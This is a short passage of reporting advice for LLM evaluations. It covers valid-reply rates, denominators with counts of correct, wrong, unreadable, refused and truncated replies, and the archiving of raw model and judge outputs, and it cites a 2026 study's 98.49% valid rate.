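- The valid-reply rate for each model and prompt. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports these rates because it leaves invalid replies out of its scores. Overall, 98.49% were valid, so the exclusions can't have changed the overall result much.
- The denominator, with separate counts of correct, wrong, unreadable, refused and cut-off replies.
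- Where to find the raw replies, including those of any judge. With these, other researchers can apply a different extraction rule or denominator without running the model again, even after its developer has withdrawn it.
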